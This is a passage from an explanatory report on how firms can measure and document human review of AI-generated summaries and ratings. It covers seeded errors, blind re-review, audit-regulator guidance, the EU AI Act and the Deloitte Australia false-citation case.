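where *p* is the observed catch rate (0.70), *n* is the number of seeded errors (60) and *z* is 1.96. The interval runs from about 57% to 80%. If the retailer needs a catch rate of at least 70%, which it can work out from the missed-problems model, this result doesn't establish that it has one. The reviewers would have to catch 49 of the 60 before the lower end reached 70%.

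The result also depends on which errors the retailer plants. The 60 planted errors might consist of 40 wrong statements, of which the reviewers caught 36, and 20 omissions, of which they caught 6. With 50 wrong statements and 10 omissions, reviewers with the same catch rates would have caught about 48, or 80%. The retailer should therefore report each kind separately, even though 6 out of 20 gives only a very rough estimate of the catch rate for omissions (15% to 52%).

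Omissions seem to be harder for machines too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak didn't count false alarms. A firm has to count them, because a reviewer who rejects every output will catch every planted error.

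An altered summary in the queue tests only the reviewer. To test the whole process, a firm can submit a report with a known problem through the supplier portal and see whether anyone acts on it. A carve-out like Brightwell's could get lost in the file conversion, the summary or the rating before a specialist can see it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for AI developers, which use AI monitors to check the work of AI agents. The test would measure the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. No AI company has published such a test of its human reviewers.

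### Override rate

The override rate is easy to collect because software can log every change. But it is of little use unless the firm also knows how often the tool is wrong.

Suppose a tool errs in 5% of its outputs, so 1,000 outputs contain 50 errors. If reviewers change 8 outputs, they have caught at most 8 ÷ 50 = 16% of the errors, and less if some of those 8 were already right. The override rate is 0.8%, which a manager could easily take as a sign that the tool is excellent.

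The 5% error rate is an estimate. If it came from 15 errors in a pilot of 300 reports, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 8%, and the 1,000 outputs might contain between 31 and 81 errors. Even if there were only 31, the reviewers caught at most about a quarter of them.

A manager who notices the gap might set a 5% override target. Reviewers would then need to make 42 more changes, and the easiest are rewording a sentence or moving a score from 35 to 36. The override rate would then match the error rate, but at least 42 errors could still be in the files. It is better to set no target, log changes of wording separately from changes of fact or rating, and have a second person judge whether a sample of the changes improved the output.

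### Blind second review

To find the errors the tool actually makes, a firm can have a second reviewer redo a random sample of finished cases. She sees the source but not the tool's output or the first reviewer's decision. The firm can then compare her findings with the tool's output and the approved version to estimate the tool's error rate, the share of its errors that the first reviewer caught, and the share of its correct answers that the first reviewer changed to wrong ones.

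The drawback of blind review is the time it takes. With an error rate of 5%, reviewers have to check about 1,200 reports to find 60 real errors, and at two hours each that is 2,400 hours. Four blind reviews a week take only eight hours, but they find about ten errors a year. This is enough to notice a tool that is getting much worse, but too few to estimate the catch rate well, so the firm still needs seeded errors.

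The second reviewer will also miss some errors. Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 errors, the second finds 30, and 15 of these are the same. The first reviewer caught half of the errors that the second found, so if their misses are unrelated, she presumably caught half of all errors. That puts the total at 40, although the two found only 35 between them. The true total is probably higher, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an experiment in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. When the two reviewers disagree, a third person should check the source to settle the matter instead of assuming that the second reviewer is right.

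### Objections to seeded errors

Errors planted to test reviewers may be easier to find than real ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of varying severity in scientific papers and found that almost every AI system caught more of the blatant ones than the subtle ones. Human reviewers presumably do the same, so a firm that plants only obvious errors will overrate its reviewers.

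Ghanem proposes a ratio, intended for software, that can test for this. The ratio is the checker's miss rate on the tool's real errors divided by its miss rate on seeded errors. Suppose the retailer's reviewers miss 30% of the seeded errors, and two years of blind reviews find 20 real errors, 12 of which (60%) the reviewers missed. The ratio is 2, so the 70% catch rate on seeded errors greatly overstates how well the reviewers catch real ones. A ratio based on 20 errors is imprecise, but it is a good enough reason to plant errors that are harder to catch, ideally modeled on the real ones the reviewers missed.

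Reviewers may also learn to recognise seeded errors, especially if the firm reuses them or one person writes them all in the same style. The firm can retire each error after a few uses and compare catch rates on old and new ones. Seeding also changes how common errors are. Adding 60 seeded errors to 1,000 outputs that already contain 50 raises the share of faulty outputs from 5% to about 10%, and people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are more common. To limit this effect, the retailer, which receives 60 reports a week, could spread the 60 seeded errors over a year, at about one a week.

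The firm should tell reviewers that it plants errors, because they will find out anyway and may resent the secrecy. If knowing this makes them more careful, that is a benefit, as long as the firm continues to plant errors. But the firm shouldn't use the results to rank reviewers, because the samples are too small. With two reviewers, each would see about 30 planted errors a year, and catching 21 of them is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 52% to 83%.

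The most serious objection to planting errors is that someone may act on one, so a known error must never reach a live file. In supplier reviews, the software can hold every case with a planted error after the reviewer's decision, until the person running the test has removed the altered output and sent the original to another reviewer. The manager who renews the contract then never sees the altered version. The person running the test should also keep a list of all cases with planted errors and check every day where each one is.

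Planting errors in live work is riskier in a financial audit, because colleagues may use a workpaper before anyone has signed it off. An audit firm should plant errors only in copies of completed audits, on a separate system. The reviewers will then know they are taking a test and will probably check more carefully than usual, so the firm should treat their catch rate as an upper limit on the rate in real audits.

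### Time, agreement and faults found later

Software can log review time from when a reviewer opens a case until she approves it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* separates the time before a monitor flags a problem, the wait until a person looks at it, and the time until someone fixes it. A similar split would help the retailer, where a report that took three days may have sat in the queue for nearly all of that time and been reviewed for four minutes.

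A very short review time is good evidence that the reviewer didn't read the source, but a long one doesn't show that she did, because she may have left the file open during lunch. Requiring a minimum time would encourage reviewers to leave files open. A log of the pages she opened is more informative, though it can't show how carefully she read them.

The firm should record review time alongside the catch rate, because a catch rate applies only to the amount of checking done when it was measured. Lijo had an AI reviewer look for planted wrong figures. It caught 32% of them when it could look up one line, 48% when it could look up three, and 100% when it could look up all nine. Human reviewers' catch rates may rise at a different pace as they check more, but a rate measured in a quiet month is still a poor guide to a busy month, when reviewers have less time to check.

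To measure agreement, a firm can have two reviewers rate the same 100 reports. Suppose they agree on 88. If each rates 90 of the reports low-risk, they would agree on about 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). They reached 6 of the 18 possible agreements above chance, which gives a score of 0.33 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that they understand "low risk" differently, despite agreeing on 88% of the reports. The exercise works only if the reviewers can't see the tool's ratings, because two reviewers who always accepted those ratings would agree every time. Even when reviewers rate independently, agreement doesn't show that their ratings are correct.

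Tracking defects found after approval is the only one of these measures that captures real consequences. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI developers record what each defect was, when it was found, what kind of human review the output had received and how much AI had helped with that review. They would then report, by severity, the share of outputs with defects and the time to discovery. A compliance team could collect the same details from incidents, complaints and the next year's reports.

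Counts of faults found after approval make recent work look better than older work, because its faults have had less time to surface. A team should therefore compare reports over the same length of time, such as the faults found within six months of approval for reports approved in spring and in autumn. The count also rises when people search harder, and it misses the many faults that never surface.

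### From pilot to regular monitoring

A pilot should measure how often the tool is wrong and how many of its errors the reviewers catch. The retailer could run the tool on 300 reports and have experienced readers work on the same reports without seeing its output. The retailer's reviewers would then check a few hundred other outputs, 60 of which have had errors planted in them, at the depth and pace planned for normal work. The retailer should decide before the pilot what results would stop the launch, because afterwards people will have plans that depend on the tool and will be tempted to accept whatever results it achieved.

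After the launch, the retailer could plant one error and do four blind reviews each week. It could check overrides and review times every month, check faults found later every quarter, and repeat the agreement exercise once a year. It would need to test again after any change to the model, the prompts, the weights or the cut-off. The FRC's 2026 guidance advises firms to control whether and how updates reach their tools, but a firm that buys a tool may not hear about every update. Such a firm can rerun the same 50 old reports each month and look for differences in the results.

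One seeded error a week makes 13 a quarter, which is enough to detect only a large decline in the catch rate. Suppose the retailer investigates whenever reviewers catch five or fewer of the 13. If the catch rate is still 70%, this rule gives a false alarm in about 2% of quarters. If the rate has fallen to 40%, the rule detects the decline in about 57% of quarters. A firm that needs to know sooner has to plant more errors, which then make up more of the queue.

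### When to review more closely or withdraw the tool

Measuring review only helps if the firm has decided which results it will act on. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* criticizes AI developers for publishing measures of how much of their research AI does without saying at what level they would limit it. It proposes that independent auditors test whether staff understand their AI-assisted work. If they didn't, work on it would stop until they did. A unit that failed repeatedly would be barred from releasing anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. Nobody has reported trying this, but the same steps would suit a review team.

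The right response depends on whether the tool or the review has got worse. If the tool's error rate is steady but reviewers catch fewer errors, they may need smaller caseloads or better training. If the tool makes more errors, closer review is only a temporary fix until someone repairs or replaces the tool. The numbers in the table are for the retailer, and another firm would have to set its own.

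| What the retailer finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch five or fewer of a quarter's 13 seeded errors | Reduces caseloads and has them read every source in full until they pass a new test with 60 errors |
| Six or more of a quarter's 52 blind reviews find an error by the tool, when the pilot suggested two or three | Has reviewers read every source in full and tests the tool again |
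| The same kind of omission gets past reviewers twice | Sends every report with that feature to a specialist |
| The vendor changes the model | Has reviewers read every source in full until the tool passes the pilot tests again |
| A serious error affects a decision, and the same fault appears in other reports | Suspends the tool for that type of report |
| The tool fails again after a repair, or the tool and reviewers together miss more problems than unaided readers would | Withdraws the tool |

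After a withdrawal, the retailer should also recheck some of its past approvals. If the tool passed its tests in March and failed in June, nobody knows when it went wrong, so the recheck should cover the reports approved between the two tests, starting with the suppliers where a missed problem could do the most harm.

The retailer also needs a way to work without the tool. Reading a week's 60 reports in full takes 120 hours, and its two reviewers have 50 hours between them, enough for 25 reports. FRC reviewers found that only some of the six audit firms had written policies for retiring a tool. The retailer's policy should list the suppliers whose reports people would read first and those whose contracts could wait.

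## Recording the review and deciding who answers for it

The retailer needs each case record to show which version of the tool wrote the summary and how much of the source the reviewer read. Without those details, a signature and a date aren't enough to work out which past approvals to recheck after a tool fails.

Suppose the retailer's reviewer searches the annexes of the Castell audit, finds the locked exits and changes the rating. Her record could look like this:

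| What to record | Entry for Castell Knitwear |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | Supplier summary tool 4.2, with the prompts and weights approved in March |
| Source material | The factory's original file, 60 pages including Annexes A to C |
| Output | The tool's five-statement summary and "Low risk" rating, both unedited |
| What she checked | All five links, the contents page, and pages 45 to 60 with the summary closed |
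| What she didn't check | The main text, apart from the linked passages |
| What she changed and why | Added the locked exits on page 56 and raised the rating to "High", because a fire could trap forty people |
| Who, when and what next | Her name, 14 May, 41 minutes, escalated to the factory-safety specialist |

Reviewers will be tempted to leave out what they didn't check. But if someone later finds a serious problem on page 29, a list of the unchecked pages will show that nobody had looked there. Without it, a colleague would probably assume that the reviewer had read the whole audit and missed the problem.

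The firm also needs to keep the tool's unedited output. If the software saves only the final version, the reviewer's corrections overwrite the tool's errors, and the firm can't work out how often the tool is wrong or which errors its reviewers catch.

Software can record the version, the file, the pages the reviewer opened and the minutes she spent, so she only has to write what she changed, why, and what she skipped.

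### What the firm keeps centrally and what goes on the audit file

A financial audit file holds the evidence and reasoning for one client's audit. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) explains which facts about an AI tool belong there and which the firm can record once for all its audits. The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more it can record centrally, while a tool built or adapted for one client needs more documentation on that client's file.

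| Topic | Kept centrally | On the audit file |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool does, its objective and the broad type of technology | A brief explanation, and how the tool helps to assess risk or gather evidence |
| Version | When the firm approved and retired each version | The version used, unless software blocks all but the latest approved one |
| Suitability | The criteria for using the tool | How this audit met them, including how the team made sure the input data was complete and accurate |
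| Testing and approval | The steps in certification, and who governs the tool | Evidence of approval for this audit, unless the firm approved the tool for all audits |
| Settings and prompts | The choice of model and how the firm developed the tool | Any changes the team made, and the data and prompts it entered |
| Output | Training on how to interpret the output and counter automation bias | How the team used the output to reach a conclusion or plan further work |

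If the firm cannot get some of the central information from a vendor, it can rely on an independent opinion that the tool works as intended. If the vendor updates the tool continuously without version numbers, the firm has to document how it ensures the tool remains suitable. In that case, each file should at least show the date and time of the run, because nothing else connects an output to the state of the tool that produced it.

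The FRC's worked example shows why an audit team should record its reasoning on the audit file. The team uses AI to look for unusual journal entries in a company's accounting records. The tool selects several because their values are uncommon for entries with that description posted at that time. The team finds that the values are correct, which suggests that the unusual entries may be the ones the tool didn't select. It examines those too and finds that the transactions are genuine but someone gave them the wrong description. The team then records why it concluded that there was no fraud and why it believes no other entries have wrong descriptions. If it had written only "no exceptions", nobody could tell that it had questioned the tool's selection.

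The FRC's guidance doesn't include a separate entry for which outputs a person compared with the source or corrected. A firm that copied its headings into a form could therefore document the tool well but the review poorly. Such a firm should add the rows from the Castell record.

The FRC also accepts that a team may document less about a tool if it checks all the output against the cited sources. This is sensible for fabricated claims but less convincing for omissions, which citation checks don't reveal. A later reader still needs to know that a tool determined what was included.

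The FRC may require no documentation in the audit file for chatbots, drafting aids and other tools that don't perform audit procedures, as long as an experienced auditor could understand the basis for the audit opinion without it. It worries that too much documentation takes up time that auditors could use better. A firm might still want to mark AI-drafted workpapers, because a supervisor who knows that AI wrote a draft can look for the faults such drafts tend to have.

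### Existing duties in the United States

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the audits of companies listed in the United States. Its rules on supervision and documentation have no separate provisions for AI, so the ordinary duties apply.

The PCAOB's supervision standard, *AS 1201*, gives primary responsibility for an audit to the engagement partner, who leads it. Other team members can help to supervise, but this doesn't reduce the partner's responsibility. The partner must personally review enough of the documentation to determine that the significant judgements were appropriate and that the evidence supports the conclusions in the report. How closely the team supervises a piece of work depends partly on the risk of material misstatement and on the skill of the person who did it.

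The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires the file to show clearly that someone did the work, who did it, who reviewed it and when. An amended version that takes effect on 15 December 2026 keeps this requirement. An experienced auditor with no connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded.

The standard also requires an auditor to keep any information she has identified on a significant issue that contradicts her final conclusion. Suppose a tool warns that a large contract includes a right to a refund, and she overrules it after deciding that the clause has expired. If the contract is significant to the audit, the file should contain both the warning and the evidence that the clause had expired, even though she concluded that there was no problem.

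The team must finish its reviews before the firm releases its report, and has 14 days after the release to assemble the final file. After that, it can add documents, with a name, date and reason, but can't delete any. If the file lacks evidence of some work, an oral explanation alone isn't enough to prove that the team did it. A reviewer who read every page of the minutes but recorded only her approval could find it hard to show two years later that she had read them.

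The PCAOB's *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024) reports what firms, mostly larger ones, said about applying these duties to generative AI, which they then used mainly for administration and research. Some told the regulator's staff that a person who used the tool remained responsible for the results, and that supervisors should review the work as diligently as if no AI had been involved. Equal diligence was a natural starting point, but a supervisor used to checking a junior's work may look for arithmetic slips and unfinished steps, and not notice that a fluent AI summary has omitted a carve-out.

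The regulator's leaders have since raised different concerns. In the PCAOB's *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, a speech from autumn 2025, a board member suggested that "human-in-the-lead" might be a better aim than a human in the loop, and warned that AI could erode auditors' critical thinking and scepticism. In another speech to the same advisory group (PCAOB, 2025), the speaker argued that the regulator shouldn't be the outlier in discouraging useful technology. In 2026 George Botic, who was acting chair until February, asked for views on whether auditing standards need updating for AI, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*. Botic's successor, Jim Logothetis, believes AI can do only part of an auditor's job, Hood reported in September in *PCAOB's Logothetis* (2026).

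None of this has yet produced a rule. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, its agenda as of November 2026, lists five current standard-setting projects. None is about reviewing AI output, though the fraud project may cover technology. The PCAOB is still researching how auditors and companies use new technology. Its staff also plan guidance on the use of what they call "super intelligence" by companies in financial reporting and by auditors. The term is apparently a new name for AI, since an earlier description of the technology project, quoted by Thomson Reuters, used "artificial intelligence". The agenda gives no date for the guidance.

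The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, writes the standards for audits of US private companies. Its Auditing Standards Board is considering whether auditors need guidance on generative and agentic AI, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*.

### International standards and Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The International Standards on Auditing, which the UK adapts for its own use, also put responsibility on the engagement partner. The explanatory material in ISA 220, the standard on managing the quality of an audit, already lists automation bias among the biases that can weaken scepticism. ISA 230 requires the file to show who reviewed the work, when, and to what extent. The requirement to record the extent goes a little further than the American rule, but a firm can meet it by recording which work the reviewer covered, without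 saying how they checked each output.

Recent revisions to the international standards cover fraud and going concern (whether a company can stay in business), but neither revision is a standard on AI. The PCAOB is considering whether to align its own standards with them. The international board has also been working on new standards for audit evidence, partly because of changes in technology.

The European Union's AI Act deals with human review more directly. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary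 competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time for each review.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 delayed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law covers.

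Annex III lists specific high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a job, a loan or public benefits. Rating compliance reports on a payroll company's security or a factory's fire exits isn't on the list, however important the ratings are, so most tools of the kind described here probably fall outside Article 14.

Whether a tool is high-risk can depend on how the firm uses its output. If the retailer's tool rated Castell as a supplier, it would probably not be high-risk. If Castell used a similar tool on the same inspection notes to score individual supervisors and decide whom to promote, it would probably come under the Act's employment category. Some listed uses are exempt if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but the exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people. A firm should get legal advice on each use, because the vendor's description of the product isn't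 enough to determine whether that use is high-risk.

### Deloitte Australia's false references

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The contract was worth A$439,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. Although the title of the work included the word "assurance", it was a consultancy report on a government system, not an audit of accounts, so it is not direct evidence of how well financial auditors review AI output.

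Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. On 22 August a journalist sent DEWR a list of errors found by a welfare academic, whom Storyboard18 identifies as Christopher Rudge of the University of Sydney. According to letters DEWR later released, the report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that she confirmed don't exist, one of them on five pages. It also cited an article that seemed not to exist and gave the wrong title for a real one by Terry Carney. The journalist's message added that Deloitte had used Carney's article to justify a design principle, although the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune that the report also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

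In September Deloitte told Australia's finance department that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR had agreed to AI tools for a different purpose, analysing computer code. It complained that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed references without telling it that AI was the cause. Deloitte acknowledged that it hadn't followed its own policy on telling the client about AI.

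The released letters don't record what Deloitte's staff checked before delivering the report. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". The case is therefore better evidence of what happens when a firm doesn't follow its review process than of how many errors a proper review would miss. Anyone who had looked up Crawford's books in a library catalogue would not have found them. The misuse of Carney's article was harder to spot because the article exists, so a reviewer would have had to read some of it.

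The firm appears to have treated the AI's work as formatting, which people seldom check as closely as analysis. But completing a citation adds factual claims to the document, and summarising a judgment requires interpreting what the court said. If the file had recorded each use of AI, including those that looked clerical, the reviewer would have known where to look.

Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a review of the whole report. The firm corrected the references and the case summary, and added a description of the AI that the department had agreed to. Its covering letter doesn't list a similar disclosure for the AI used for the citations. Deloitte maintained that the errors didn't affect its findings or recommendations. This may be true, since most of the report concerned an IT system, but the people who reached that conclusion worked for Deloitte.

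DEWR demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment, A$97,587.11 including tax, and later confirmed that the firm would do so. The repayment was about 22% of the contract's reported value, so the government still paid roughly A$341,000. Deloitte also bore the cost of the corrections and suffered damage to its reputation. The academic who did the checking that the firm had left out was not part of the contract.

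### Whether a required check shifts the blame

Deloitte's apology came from its chief executive, and the published letters don't blame an individual reviewer. Critics of human oversight worry about cases where the reviewer does get blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person beside an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. Such a person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers.

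In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it makes faulty tools easier to adopt while shifting responsibility to front-line staff. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm first, and then to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

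Audit regulators reply that someone has to be responsible, and it can't be the software. In City AM's *AI will not replace auditors' judgment, says regulator chief*, FRC chief executive Richard Moriarty describes its role as regulating "the accountable people for the deployment, the use, the control, and the assurance" around algorithms. When the FRC published its 2026 guidance on review depth, it added that firms and Responsible Individuals (the people authorised to sign audit opinions in the UK, usually partners) remain accountable for audit quality, according to PQ Magazine's *New innovative FRC guidance on audit and AI*.

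This is a better reply to Elish than it may appear, because the person named is the partner rather than the junior who opened the links. A partner can refuse to sign, ask for more staff or tell the team not to use a tool. The firm, which chose the tool and set the budget, is accountable too. If a summary of board minutes leaves out a lawsuit, the regulator can ask the partner why nobody read the minutes and ask the firm why its method allowed that.

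The reply is weaker on Green's point. Naming a partner establishes who will answer for a failure, but it doesn't make the review any more likely to find an error. The partner sees a file others prepared, and if it contains an incomplete summary and a junior's approval, he may have no reason to look further. The FRC's 2025 review of the six largest firms found that none formally measured how automated tools affected audit quality, so a partner at one of those firms would have had little evidence of the kind Green wants. Green wrote about governments, but his demand for evidence applies equally well to auditors. A firm can meet much of it by seeding errors and running blind reviews.

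The problem gets worse if machines also do the checking. Christina Ho, a former PCAOB board member, now works for Oath, an audit firm built around AI. In The Daily Upside's *Christina Ho Has Questions About Your Audit Bill*, she says the firm wants "machine checking machine", while a qualified partner still signs the opinion. Oath charges 25% less than traditional firms, so she has an interest in the model, but she also names automation bias as one of her biggest concerns about it. The partner may be answering for work that nobody has read, so the signature is meaningful only if the partner has good evidence of what the checking machine misses.

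Compliance teams have less protection than auditors, because usually no regulator has decided who answers for a supplier's rating. Suppose the retailer gives one reviewer all 60 weekly reports, and in her 25 minutes on Castell she opens the links but never reaches Annex C. A fire then kills workers behind the locked exits. If the record shows only "Reviewed and approved" above her name, she will look careless and the manager who gave her 60 reports won't appear in it, which is the situation Elish describes.

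A truthful record changes who has to explain what happened. If the reviewer can write "Links checked, annexes not read, 25 minutes available", anyone who investigates can see that the caseload left no time for the search. But if nobody reads these records, they can also become an excuse for both the reviewer and the firm. The software should therefore block the contract in any severe case with an unread annex until a manager either finds time for the search or accepts the risk in his own name.

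The retailer can divide responsibility in advance according to who controls what. The central team answers for the tool, its weights and its cut-off. The manager who sets the caseload answers for giving reviewers 40 minutes per report. The reviewer answers for doing the checks she recorded and raising what she found. The manager who renews the contract answers for that decision, including any decision to go ahead without a full review. A reviewer should also be able to return a case as unreviewed without harming her performance figures. If she can't, she is responsible for reviews she has no authority to decline, and the retailer shouldn't ask her to sign them.
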